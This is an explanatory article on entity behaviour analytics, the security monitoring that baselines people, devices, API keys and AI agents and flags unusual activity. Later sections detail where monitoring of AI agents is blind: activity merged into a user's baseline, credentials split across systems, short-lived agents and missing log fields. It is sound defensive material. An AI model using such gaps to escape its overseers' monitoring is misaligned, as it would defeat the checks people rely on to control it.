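# Entity behaviour analytics for people, devices, API keys and AI agents

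## What entity behaviour analytics is and why it is used

Entity behaviour analytics is a computer security method that detects misuse by looking for unusual activity. Software records how each person, device or program on a network normally acts, compares new activity with that record, and reports the differences to human analysts. Vendors usually sell it as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). Companies buy it mainly to catch outsiders who have taken over a legitimate account and employees who abuse their access. Since 2025, some products have also covered AI agents.

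Entity behaviour analytics fills a gap in access control. An access check compares the password, key or token that a caller presents with the one on file. A thief who has copied an API key (a secret string that one program sends to another to prove its identity) passes this check because the copy is identical to the owner's key. The theft can then be detected only from when and where the key is used, which records it opens and how many.

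In a large case of this kind that came to light in August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, a sales-software company whose Drift chatbot connects to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Google's investigators at first traced the thefts to the Salesforce connection, then found two days later that the attackers had also taken tokens for other connections (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). According to Google, as reported by Krebs on Security (2025), the theft ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. The tokens were still valid when the attackers used them to export customer records, so a check of the tokens alone would not have detected the theft.

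Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found that attackers first got in through credential abuse in 13 per cent of cases. This used to be the most common way in, but the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, at 31 per cent, has overtaken it. Credential abuse occurred at some point in the attack in 39 per cent of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The gap between the 13 and 39 per cent figures suggests that many intruders break in by another route and obtain working credentials once inside, after which an access check can no longer distinguish them from staff.

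### Four entities on an ordinary day

An entity is anything whose activity the software tracks under one identity, such as a person, a device, a service account, an API key or an AI agent. The examples from here on involve four entities at an invented company, a building-supplies wholesaler in Leeds.

The first is an accounts clerk. She signs in from the office at about 08:30, opens the accounting system and the shared invoice mailbox, and looks at about fifty supplier records before she leaves at five. At the end of each month she stays until seven and looks at three times as many records. Her laptop, a separate entity, runs the same twenty-odd programs every day, exchanges data with a dozen company servers, and sends little outside the company apart from email.

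The nightly backup service has no human user. It starts at 01:00, presents its API key from one server, copies every table of the finance database to a storage account, and stops at about 02:10. It does nothing else, and its routine has not changed for months. Security staff use the term "non-human identity" for an identity that software uses to authenticate itself.

The invoice agent's behaviour is harder to summarise. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. This one reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, and prepares a payment for the clerk to approve. Today it handles 34 invoices, most of which take six or seven actions. One from a Polish supplier takes nineteen, because the currency differs from the one on the order and the agent searches old correspondence for an explanation. Nobody specified those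 nineteen actions in advance, and the next unusual invoice will lead to different ones.

### From log record to alert

Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* lists four stages, which are data collection, baselining, anomaly detection and alerting. One event at the wholesaler can pass through all four. The times and scores in this example are made up.

Somebody uses the backup service's API key at 02:47 on a Thursday to read the table of suppliers' bank details. The database logs the time, the key's identifier, the caller's network address, the table's name and the number of rows it returned, 11,200. The analytics software collects the log entry, looks up the key's identifier in an inventory, and adds the event to the history of the backup service, the entity the key belongs to.

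The software then compares an entity's activity with its baseline, the stored description of what is normal for that entity. It builds the baseline during a warm-up, an initial learning period when its alerts do not yet count. In *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018), analysts at the research firm Gartner, told buyers to allow at least 30 days for a trial, partly for this learning. They also described baselines as based on an entity's own past and on the behaviour of its peer group, meaning entities similar enough that one helps to judge another. The clerk has peers in the accounts department. The backup service has none, so the software compares it only with its own past, which is very regular.

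The event deviates from the baseline in three ways. It happened after 02:10, when the service should have stopped, it came from a new network address, and the service read only one table, which it had never done before. A deviation is any activity that differs from the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. Each deviation the software detects counts as a signal, as does a match with a fixed rule. Each of these three signals is weak. A new address appears whenever the IT department moves a server, and a job runs at an odd hour whenever it fails and restarts.

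The software therefore combines an entity's recent signals into a risk score, which Sadowski and colleagues say usually runs from zero to 100. The backup service's score has been 3 since the spring. It now jumps to 81 because the service rarely departs from its normal behaviour and has just done so in three ways at once. The score crosses the wholesaler's threshold, and an alert appears in an analyst's queue with the signals listed beneath it. The analyst rings the engineer who looks after the backups.

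### Unusual and malicious

The engineer may answer that she was up late testing a restore from a new server and wanted one table to check, or that she was asleep. The log line could be the same in both cases, so refining the baseline would not distinguish them. According to Sadowski and colleagues, software that learns normal behaviour without labelled examples of attacks can establish that an act is abnormal, but the analyst must decide whether it is bad. Microsoft, which sells such a product, also acknowledges that anomalies by themselves do not necessarily indicate anything suspicious, though several at successive stages of an attack point to greater risk.

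Harmless activity that resembles an attack is common enough that researchers build it into their tests. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the network of a very large internet company and included 26 types of attack along with harmless look-alikes such as emergency repairs, product launches and nightly backups. A backup resembles data theft because it reads a great deal of data in a short time, at night, with no human present.

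The software can also miss real misuse, which is harder to notice than a false alarm because it produces no alert. Suppose the clerk had been copying supplier records for a competitor since before the wholesaler installed the software. The copying would have become part of her baseline during the warm-up, so further copying would look normal. Sadowski and colleagues warn that a user, or a whole peer group, may be bad from the start of profiling.

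A harmful act can also look routine. A clerk can divert a payment by changing one bank account number, which she does several times a month for legitimate reasons. If a fraudster sends the invoice agent a convincing forgery that quotes a real purchase order, the agent reads it, finds the order and prepares the payment, as it does with a genuine invoice. The harm is only in the document's content, so comparing the agent's actions with its baseline cannot reveal the fraud.

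Some entities' normal behaviour is so varied that little can stand out against it. Sadowski and colleagues gave system administrators and software developers as examples. They judged in 2018 that profiling had not yet proved effective for these groups, and that organisations still had to write some rules of their own.

An alert therefore indicates only how, and by roughly how much, activity under an identity differed from its history. It does not establish who held the credential or what they wanted.

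### What analysts can afford to read

The practical limit on the method is that somebody has to check each alert. Canale argues that a detection team runs short of attention long before it runs short of computing power, and judges every detector within an alert budget, the number of false alarms analysts have time to read each day, which Canale sets at ten. The simulated network, with 200 people and 343 devices, produced 415,040 events a day. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one event in 10,000 would raise about 41 false alarms a day, four times the budget.

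Two further measures of a detector's results are recall, the share of real attacks it finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that concern a real attack. Recall is calculated from attacks and precision from alerts because one attack often sets off several alerts. Suppose the wholesaler has five attacks in an unusually bad month, and the software raises 300 alerts, twelve of which concern four of the attacks. Recall is four out of five, or 80 per cent, and precision is twelve out of 300, or 4 per cent. The other 288 alerts are false alarms, but they come to just under ten a day, so the analysts can still read them all. Recall is of little use to a buyer without a count of false alarms, because a detector that flagged every event would score 100 per cent.

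Older tools work from fixed rules and signatures. A rule is a condition that somebody writes in advance, such as "alert on any database read after midnight". A signature is the recognisable pattern of a known attack. Both apply equally to everyone, which is a problem for the wholesaler. The midnight rule would fire on every backup, so the staff would exempt the backup service, and a thief with its key would be exempt too. In Canale's simulation, signatures that matched each event by itself found 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1 per cent. A system that grouped rule matches and baseline deviations by entity, and gave less weight to signals that fire often, found 49 per cent with no more than ten false alarms a day. These are best-case results, because the simulator logs every layer of the network and supplies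 every link between identities. They don't justify dropping rules, since rule matches were part of the evidence in the better system. Signatures need few resources and catch known attacks at once, and Sadowski and colleagues recommend running both.

### From Denning's model to AI agents

The idea predates the products. In 1987 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, and proposed that software check each new audit record against statistical profiles of normal use. Denning called the initiators of activity "subjects". These were normally users but could also be processes acting on a user's behalf, so her paper is a precedent for the later extension from users to other entities.

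The security industry took that step in the mid-2010s. Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics* records that Gartner's first guide to the market, in August 2014, was titled *Market Guide for User Behavior Analytics*. The next edition, of 22 September 2015, had "User and Entity" in its title, and IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* credits Gartner with coining the term that year. The change was meant to improve detection. Varonis (2015), a data-security vendor listed in the guide, quoted its advice to favour products that profile users together with their peer groups and devices, because this detects abusive users more accurately. By 2018 larger security firms were buying specialist UEBA vendors, and Sadowski and colleagues predicted that UEBA would cease to exist as a separate market by 2021 because broader products would absorb its techniques.

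AI agents joined the list of entities on 9 September 2025, when Exabeam (2025), a security-software company, announced that its platform would take in activity records from Google Agentspace, a Google product for running agents inside companies, and apply its existing insider-threat analytics to agents. Exabeam published no recall or false-alarm figures with the announcement. The company calls itself the first to apply UEBA to AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (2026) quotes an Exabeam executive to that effect, and BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents* carries the same claim, so the two articles are not independent support for it.

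Microsoft followed in November 2025, when it extended its identity-protection service to agents. Microsoft says the service determines a baseline for an agent's normal activity and then monitors the agent for anomalies. Abnormal AI, a smaller vendor whose products analyse behaviour across users and systems, added a product for agent security in October 2026, according to *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (Lagonsin, 2026). A month later, agents topped security teams' plans for spending on behavioural tools, but many of those teams were struggling to establish what normal activity is for an agent, according to *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

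## Linking each event to the right entity

A baseline describes an entity only if the events in it are that entity's own. Most log records hold an account name, a key identifier, a device's serial number or a network address, and the analytics software has to work out which entity produced the event. If it splits one entity's activity between two baselines, each holds only part of the history, and ordinary behaviour looks new. If it merges two entities into one baseline, the range of normal behaviour becomes too wide, and an attack through one entity can look like the other's routine activity.

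### From log lines to one history

Each system at the wholesaler writes its logs in its own format. When the accounts clerk signs in and opens a supplier record, the sign-in service logs her email address and the accounting database logs a short username. The security software on her laptop logs the laptop's serial number but not who is using it. The timestamps also differ, because the database uses universal time and in summer records her 08:30 start as 07:30.

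Normalisation copies every record into the same fields, with times on the same clock:

| Field | Sign-in service | Accounting database | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | her email address | username AC07 | not recorded |
| What | sign-in | read | program start |
| On which resource | accounting system | supplier 4471 | accounting program |
| From where | office network address | office network address | laptop WS-0212 |
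| Result | allowed | one row returned | started |

Canale maps outside logs onto a similar set of fields: principal (the person or service that acts), device, host, action and detail.

The three records now have the same format but still carry three different identifiers, so the software joins them through identity tables. The staff directory links the email address and username to the clerk and lists her department, which determines her peer group. The device inventory links laptop WS-0212 to her. A service registry does the same for programs, so the software can trace a key or a running job to the backup service. In Canale's simulation, the registry also lists the data each service uses and the traffic it may send outside.

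The clerk and her laptop remain separate entities with separate baselines. The join lets the software count a signal on the laptop towards the clerk's risk score as well, so a strange program on the laptop and a strange sign-in on her account both raise her score.

### What a missing table costs

Canale measured the value of these tables by withholding them, one at a time, from detectors on the simulated network. The main result was for fusion, which combines rule matches and baseline deviations by entity. It raised 31 false alarms a day with every table in place and 51 without the device inventory, an increase of 64 per cent. The number rose because a person's device and account became two entities, each with half the evidence, and both set off alerts.

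Within the budget of ten false alarms a day, fusion found 52 per cent of attacks with the inventory and 51 per cent without it, so most of the extra false alarms must have scored lower than the attacks it found. Without the inventory, a team that checks every alert would have had twenty more to read each day, but a team that reads only the highest-scoring alerts would hardly have noticed. The other tables mattered less, and withholding the registry of approved software builds had no measurable effect because other logs also recorded the unapproved builds.

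Canale also randomly deleted identifiers from individual events, at rates of up to 30 per cent. False alarms rose from 31 to 38 a day with fusion, and from 318 to 512 with baselines alone. They probably rose less with fusion because it usually waits for a second signal before it alerts.

These figures come from three simulated periods in which every remaining link was correct. Real inventories also contain wrong links, such as a laptop still listed under an employee who left in March. While a missing link splits an entity, a wrong one can merge two people. Merging tends to suppress alerts, so false alarms would be a poor measure of the damage.

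### Shared keys, changing addresses and short-lived agents

Even complete tables cannot separate programs that share a credential. Suppose the wholesaler's developers reuse the backup service's API key for a reporting program and a stock-checking script. The database logs the same key identifier for all three. The baseline now includes single-table reads as well as full copies, during most hours of the day and from several addresses. The 02:47 read of the suppliers' bank details would then look much like the reporting program's work.

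Analysts can sometimes tell the programs apart by their network addresses or by the user-agent string, a label that a program sends with each web request to identify itself. Exabeam's July 2026 white paper, *Agent Behavior Analytics*, lists user-agent strings and request patterns among the clues its software uses to infer that an agent is at work. These clues aren't proof, because a thief can copy a user-agent string as easily as a key. Giving each program its own key lets analysts tell the programs apart without relying on such clues.

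Network addresses have the opposite problem, since one device may use several in a week. An office network may assign an address to the clerk's laptop in the morning and to a visitor's in the afternoon. The software must therefore check the log of address assignments to find which device had the address when the event happened. It cannot use the time the record arrived, because a laptop that has been offline can send its records hours late. Cloud service logs are harder to link because they may show one public address for everybody in the building.

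Some agents finish running before anyone can identify them. Pogorelec reports that a software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software that a program can create and delete on demand). A security team may see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if the agent existed only for one job or ran several layers deep inside another process.

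Even correct attribution does not give a short-lived agent a useful baseline. Exabeam says most of its baselines need roughly 14 days of activity, so an agent that runs for hours or days ends before those baselines are complete. Without a complete baseline, only rules that need no history can raise alerts. One remedy is to attribute the agent's activity to something that lasts longer, such as the program that created it or the template it came from. This works only if the creating program logs each agent it starts.

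### Three ways an agent appears in logs

An agent may work inside a person's session. If a clerk asks an assistant to summarise the invoice mailbox, the mail system may record that she opened 200 messages in a minute, and the agent's activity then becomes part of her baseline.

An agent may also work through delegation, acting with permissions granted by a person or another agent. These permissions often come as a chain of credentials, one for each system. In Exabeam's example, one agent appears as an API key at a code repository, a service account at a database and a mailbox address when it sends email. Its activity is split across three baselines, so none of them covers all of the agent's behaviour. If the agent read customer records and then emailed them out, each step might look normal for its credential, and nothing in the logs would connect the two steps.

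Some delegated credentials identify both the user and the agent. When an agent acts for a signed-in user through Microsoft's identity service, the access token has the user as its subject and the agent as its actor. The agent then acts as if it were the user, with the user's permissions. Analytics software that reads only the subject adds the agent's work to the user's baseline. If it also reads the actor, it can keep the agent's work separate and still link it to the user.

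In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity, which it uses to sign in everywhere. Its activity counts toward its own baseline.

Exabeam sorts agents into three tiers that roughly match these arrangements:

| Exabeam's tier | Examples it gives | How the agent usually appears | Whose baseline absorbs the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbots | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | inside a person's session | the person's |
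| 2: agents that work across company systems | Claude Code, custom agents | through several credentials | each credential's, in fragments |
| 3: "digital workers" | Devin, OpenClaw | as a formal user | the agent's own |

The match is only rough because the tiers classify products, while the logs depend on how a company sets up each product. Claude Code, a coding agent, belongs to the second tier, but if a developer runs it under her own login, its actions go into her baseline. Even chatbot logs differ. Exabeam found that ChatGPT's compliance logs include the user's email address, but one common way of collecting Gemini's logs does not consistently identify the user.

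Exabeam recommends registering agents as formal users wherever practical, because its existing detection rules then apply to them unchanged. Exabeam has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells those rules, and the white paper offers no test results to support it. But the case for registration applies to any baseline software, since a single identity means the software doesn't have to piece together an agent's activity from separate records. For agents in the second tier, Exabeam acknowledges that linking several credentials to one agent is still in research and development. Converting these agents' records to common fields makes it easier to see what happened, but it doesn't establish that the credentials belong to the same agent.

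### When the agent uses the clerk's login

The following numbers, again made up, illustrate the damage from merging. Suppose the wholesaler's IT department sets up the invoice agent under the clerk's login to save time. At 03:00 each night the agent reads between 2,000 and 9,000 supplier records to check bank details before the morning's payments, while the clerk reads about fifty a day.

On the first night the software raises an alert, because the clerk has never worked at that hour and has apparently read a hundred times her usual number of records. An analyst rings the IT department, hears about the agent and closes the alert. A month later the clerk's baseline contains thirty nights of bulk reads, and the alerts have stopped.

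Somebody then steals her password and copies 3,000 supplier records at 03:20. The agent has already read 4,000 that night, so the total of 7,000 is well within the usual range. The hour and the table are normal too. The only deviation may be a new network address, and there won't be one if the thief uses a computer inside the office. Compared with the clerk's own behaviour, the theft would have been sixty times a normal day's reading, at an hour when she had never worked.

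The agent also becomes harder to monitor. If a forged invoice leads it to open customer contracts at midday, the logs record the clerk as opening them while she is at her desk. An analyst who phones her will learn only that she knows nothing about it.

Giving the agent a separate identity keeps its future activity out of the clerk's baseline, but its past activity remains there. If the old records show which actions were the agent's, the software can exclude them and rebuild her baseline. Otherwise she needs a new warm-up period. Until it ends, the software either still treats the agent's old routine as normal for her, which a thief could exploit, or has no baseline to compare the thief's activity against.

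### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft Entra, which many companies use to manage sign-ins, gives agents separate identities through a feature called Entra Agent ID. It has been in general release since May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. It uses three kinds of object. A blueprint is the template for a type of agent, an agent identity is one instance made from it, and an agent's user account lets an instance act as a user. The wholesaler might have one invoice-agent blueprint and two agent identities, one for British suppliers and one for Polish.

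An agent identity that works by itself can have its own baseline, as can an agent's user account. When the agent acts for the clerk, analytics software must still choose whether to add the work to the subject's baseline or the actor's. Microsoft also includes the blueprint's identifier in audit records. The software could use it to pool the histories of many short-lived instances, although this assumes that instances of one blueprint do similar work.

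The blueprint is also a shared point of failure. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials while the agent identities hold the permissions, so stealing the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity under it. An intruder could then act as any of them, and each identity's baseline would show only part of the intrusion.

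Microsoft's audit logs group blueprint activity with that of applications, agent identity activity with that of service principals (the accounts of ordinary programs), and agent user account activity with that of people. The agentType field distinguishes these agent entities from ordinary ones. Sign-ins by agents may be spread across all four of Entra's sign-in logs. According to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, older monitoring rules do not recognise the new agentType values, so customers have to update those rules.

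The separation is incomplete because Microsoft Graph activity logs record agents as plain applications or users. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach mail, files and other company data. Microsoft tells customers to join these logs with the sign-in logs to identify the entries that concern agents. It also says in the same guidance that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, which is hard to reconcile with the agentType field. A company should therefore check a few of its own records before relying on that field.

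Agents also need an inventory, as devices do. Microsoft announced a registry of agents in November 2025, after learning from an earlier preview that few organisations knew how many agents they had. An unregistered agent can still work through a person's login or an old service account, and its activity will go into that entity's baseline.

### What an agent's log record needs

To attribute an agent's action and compare it with similar ones, the software needs to identify the agent, its version, its task, the person it acted for, the tool it used and the resource it acted on. The version matters because a new one may behave differently. The task and the person matter because, as Pogorelec notes, investigators may have to check an action against the agent's assignment and the permissions behind it.

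OpenTelemetry covers much of this list. It is an open-source project that defines common names for the data that software records about its own activity. The table compares the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* with an invented record of one tool call, which is an action that an agent takes through an external function.

| Needed field | Invoice agent's record | Nearest OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
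| Agent | invoice agent, Polish suppliers | agent ID and name |
| Version | 1.4 | agent version |
| Task | match invoice 20871 to its order | conversation ID, workflow name |
| Delegating person | accounts clerk | none among the generative-AI fields |
| Tool | supplier lookup | tool name |
| Resource | supplier bank details | data source ID, or the tool call's arguments |

The task field is a weak match because a conversation ID groups related messages without describing the assignment. The instructions go into a message field that developers must switch on and that is likely to contain personal data. The resource is also uncertain. A data source ID covers information stores the agent consults, but the account that receives a payment might appear only in the tool call's arguments.

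The lack of a field for the person is a larger gap. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* attributes it to the spec's intended audience. A developer can use the existing fields to see which software ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and under what limits. A company can add its own field for the person, but it then has to make every agent fill it in consistently.

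A record can also follow the conventions and omit most of the list. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every record of an agent's invocation to include the operation and the model provider, but requires the agent's ID only where applicable and its version only when available. The conventions were still in development and had no official release as of 21 August 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*), so field names may change.

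Even when an agent's records are complete, the analytics software has to match them with the records of the systems the agent uses. For example, when the agent looks up a supplier, its software logs the lookup and the database separately logs a read under the agent's key. A request identifier that appears in both logs lets the analytics software join the two entries. Matching also reveals some key thefts before the software has learned any baseline, because somebody who uses a stolen key from another computer leaves an entry in the database log with no matching entry from the agent.

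## How a baseline is built from a stream of events

Once each event has been assigned to the right entity, the software has to summarise thousands of events in a description short enough to store and compare with the next event. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes how an early system at SRI International did this. The system's profiles kept only statistics such as frequencies and means, so it did not need to store every old audit record. Any such summary discards some information, and an attack that differs from normal activity only in the discarded information will go unnoticed.

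Denning's 1987 paper already contained most of the summaries now in use:

| Baseline | Input | Stored state | Nearest idea in Denning's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things seen before | one attribute of an event, such as the country | a list of values, often with counts or dates | none of her statistical models |
| Usual amounts | a count per hour or day | number of observations, mean, variance | mean and standard deviation model |
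| Usual hours | the time of each event | one count for each hour, or each hour of the week | login counts by day and time |
| Hourly profile | several measurements of the same hour | a set of random decision trees | multivariate model |
| Likely next actions | the order of events | counts of short sequences | Markov process model |

Denning described two more statistical models. Her operational model compares a count, such as password failures in a short period, with a fixed limit. Security staff would now call this a rule. Her time series model uses the order and spacing of observations as well as their size.

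### Things seen before

The simplest baseline is a list, such as the countries the clerk has signed in from. The software looks up the country of each new sign-in. If the country isn't on the list, the software raises a signal and adds the country to the list. Canale uses 16 kinds of behavioural baseline, many of which are lists of pairs, such as a person and a device, or a job and an outside address.

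Lists have two weaknesses. Harmless new entries are common, because people get new laptops and take on new customers. A list also accepts new entries too quickly. If a thief signs in from a new country and an analyst dismisses the alert, the thief's second sign-in from there raises no signal.

Counting how often each value occurs helps with the second weakness. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, specify a method for sign-in records that they developed at the bank Wells Fargo. They offer it as a reference design and make no claim that it detects attacks better than existing methods. Their measure of how rare a value is for a user is

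rarity = −log((n + 1) / (N + K))

where n is the number of times the value occurs in the user's recent history, N is the number of events in that history and K is the number of distinct values. Adding one to n keeps the result finite for a value the user has never had. Suppose the clerk has signed in 100 times, 97 times from the office and three times from home, and K is 4. With natural logarithms, the office scores 0.06, her home 3.3 and an unknown network 4.6. After the thief's first visit, the new network would still score about 4, so a second visit would look almost as odd as the first.

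### Usual amounts

A list cannot show that somebody opened too many familiar files. To detect that, the software counts events, such as the supplier files the clerk opens each day, and stores the mean and variance of the count. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far the count is from the mean on an ordinary day.

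The software can update these figures without keeping the old counts. When observation number n arrives with the value xₙ, the new mean is

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − mₙ₋₁) / n

and a running total of squared distances gives the variance:

Mₙ = Mₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − mₙ₋₁)(xₙ − mₙ)

variance = Mₙ / (n − 1)

Denning's version stores the number of observations, their sum and the sum of their squares, which gives the same result.

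In these formulas a day from last year counts as much as yesterday. Denning suggested giving recent values more weight, and the usual way to do so is exponential forgetting, in which a fixed fraction α replaces 1/n:

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + α(xₙ − mₙ₋₁)

vₙ = (1 − α)(vₙ₋₁ + α(xₙ − mₙ₋₁)²)

Here vₙ is the variance. Each old observation loses the fraction α of its weight whenever a new one arrives. If α is 0.1, a daily observation loses half its weight in six to seven days.

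Suppose the clerk opens 48, 52, 50, 47, 53, 51, 49, 50, 46 and 54 files on ten ordinary days. The mean is 50. The squared distances from it add up to 60, so the variance is 60/9, or 6.7, and the standard deviation is 2.6. On the eleventh day, the end of the month, she opens 150. The table shows how this changes the baseline and how unusual a day with 110 files would then look. The count would reach 110 if a thief used her account to read 60 files on top of her normal 50.

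| Point in time | Mean and standard deviation, equal weights | 110 files, in standard deviations above the mean | Mean and standard deviation, α = 0.1 | 110 files, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ten ordinary days | 50.0 and 2.6 | 23 | 50.0 and 2.6 | 23 |
| After the month end | 59.1 and 30.3 | 1.7 | 60.0 and 30.1 | 1.7 |
| After 20 more days of 50 files | 53.2 and 18.0 | 3.2 | 51.2 and 11.0 | 5.3 |

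One busy day is enough to hide the theft, because it raises the standard deviation more than tenfold. Forgetting brings the standard deviation down faster, but it is still above its earlier level when the next month end arrives.

The median is much less sensitive to such a day. Ghantasala and colleagues use it to compare a user with their peers, but it also works on one person's history. The median of the clerk's eleven days is still 50, and the median distance from it is 2. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A count of 110 files is still about 20 of these scaled distances above the median. However, the software has to keep the individual counts to find a median, and it would still raise an alert at every month end.

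Counts with several peaks need a fuller description. Denning pointed out that no more than 1/d² of the values can be more than d standard deviations from the mean, whatever the shape of the data. This guarantee is weak, because at four standard deviations it still allows one value in 16, which for a daily count is more than one working day a month for every entity. The SRI system instead divided the range of each measure into 32 intervals and stored how often past values fell into each. In one example from Javitz and Valdes, very low activity is almost as unusual as very high activity, because the user rarely produces so few records.

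The choice of what to count also affects what the software can detect. In Canale's simulation, some large data thefts appeared in only one log and initially went undetected. Adding a baseline for each combination of account, table and hour caught 29 of 39 such cases. A total for the whole account could have hidden them, since a large increase in reads of one table may be small compared with the account's other activity.

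### Usual hours

The clerk's working hours need their own baseline, because a count of 50 files is the same at 03:00 as in the morning. The software keeps a count for each of the 24 hours of the day and adds one to the matching count at each event. It can then calculate how rare an hour is in the same way as it does for a country, as Ghantasala and colleagues propose.

Office activity also follows a weekly pattern. Denning proposed a separate login counter for each combination of weekday and time of day, with the option of broader groups such as weekdays and weekends. The broader groups matter because a two-week history contains each of the week's 168 hours only twice. If the clerk was away at ten on both Tuesdays, a sign-in at that time on the third Tuesday would look new. Grouping the days into weekdays and weekends leaves only 48 hourly counts to fill.

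Most false alarms from a baseline of active hours occur because bank holidays, month ends and shift changes move activity into hours that were previously quiet. This baseline also cannot detect a thief who acts only during normal working hours.

### Several measurements at once

A combination of measurements can be unusual even when each one is normal. The clerk sometimes stays until seven and sometimes opens 150 files, but she does both at the end of the month. If she stayed until seven and opened 150 files on the ninth, separate checks on her hours and her file count would both pass. Denning's multivariate model addressed this by using correlations between measures.

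The Isolation Forest, a common modern method, learns from unlabelled data how easily one observation can be separated from the rest. Canale describes each hour of an entity's activity with figures such as the number of events from each log, the number of different actions and destinations, the number of refused requests, the bytes moved and the share of events outside 07:00 to 20:00. The algorithm takes a random sample of these hours, picks one of the figures at random, and splits the sample in two at a random value within that figure's range. It then splits each part in the same way, and the repeated splits form a tree. An unusual hour tends to need far fewer splits to isolate than an ordinary one.

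The forest consists of many such trees. Ghantasala and colleagues give the standard formula for an observation's score:

s = 2^(−h / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here h is the average number of splits needed to reach the observation, n is the number of observations in each tree's sample, and H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1). The quantity c(n) adjusts for sample size and is about 10.2 when each tree has 256 hours, so an hour that takes an average of 10.2 splits to reach scores 0.5 and one that takes four scores 0.76.

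Canale trains one forest for all people, another for all devices and so on, and flags an hour that scores higher than 99.5 per cent of the training hours for its type. Because the clerk's hour is compared with everyone's hours, the forest may not flag a thief who uses her account to do what engineers do all day. Ghantasala and colleagues avoid some of this problem by giving the forest figures that are already relative to the user, such as how rare an address is for her, or her recent sign-ins divided by her usual number.

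A forest also cannot be updated one event at a time, as a mean can. Ghantasala and colleagues recompute their simpler baselines daily but retrain the forest less often, such as weekly. When the forest flags an hour, an analyst gets a score with no explanation and has to work out which figures caused it.

### Likely next actions

The baselines described so far ignore the order of events. An accounts clerk normally opens an invoice, opens the supplier's record, and then approves the payment. If she changed the supplier's bank details between the last two steps, the day's totals would be almost the same.

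Sequence baselines count runs of consecutive actions, called n-grams. From counts of three actions in a row, the software estimates the probability of action c after actions a and b:

P(c | a, b) = C(a, b, c) / C(a, b)

C(a, b, c) is the number of times the three actions have occurred in that order, and C(a, b) is the number of times a and then b have occurred, followed by any action. Suppose the clerk has opened an invoice and then a supplier record 120 times. She next approved the payment 90 times, searched old correspondence 24 times and returned to the mailbox six times. The probabilities of these three actions are 75, 20 and 5 per cent, and the probability of a change of bank details is zero. Each new event adds one to the relevant counts. Denning's Markov process model works in the same way but uses only the preceding event.

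Canale's version raises a signal if an action is not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two, provided that the entity has produced those two actions together at least 20 times. The minimum prevents signals from pairs with too little history. The limit of ten is cruder because it depends on an action's rank rather than its probability. If twelve actions are equally likely to follow a pair, two harmless ones would always raise a signal, while an action with a probability of one in a thousand raises none if it ranks tenth.

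A model with a longer memory describes behaviour more exactly but needs far more data. With 50 possible actions there are 2,500 possible pairs and 125,000 possible triples, most of which the clerk will never produce. Ju and Vardi's *A Hybrid High-order Markov Chain Model for Computer Intrusion Detection* (1999) profiled users' commands mostly with a model that looked several commands back, and occasionally with one that ignored order. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter compared several models of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. They concluded that methods weaker than hidden Markov models, which infer unseen states behind a sequence, were likely to be sufficient. Their conclusion applies to programs, which repeat themselves far more than people do.

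Sequence baselines usually discard timing. Canale notes that the n-gram model's score does not change when only the intervals between events change. Someone who runs through the clerk's usual steps in two seconds would therefore get the same score as the clerk taking ten minutes.

### How far back to look

Every baseline needs a rule for how long past activity counts. The SRI system used exponential forgetting. Once a day it multiplied the stored frequencies by a decay factor before adding the new day's activity, and Javitz and Valdes recommended a factor that halves the weight of old activity every 30 days. An action from 90 days ago would keep an eighth of its original weight.

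Microsoft Sentinel, a security-monitoring product, uses look-back windows instead. An event counts while it is inside the window and stops counting when it leaves. Microsoft documents a separate window for each type of signal:

| Signal in Sentinel | Look-back in days |
|---|---|
| First time the user performed this action | 180 |
| First time the user connected from this country | 90 |
| First time the user connected with this browser | 30 |
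| Action, application, browser or country uncommon for this user | 10 |
| Burst of similar operations by the user | 7 |

A few counts, such as the number of devices a user adds, have a window of only five days. Sentinel rebuilds the baseline for each use, which suits windows of different lengths.

A "first time" in Sentinel therefore means the first time within the window. The wholesaler counts its stock once a year, so with a 180-day window each count would look like the clerk's first. Browsers have a shorter window than actions, perhaps because people change browsers more often, though Microsoft gives no reasons for the window lengths.

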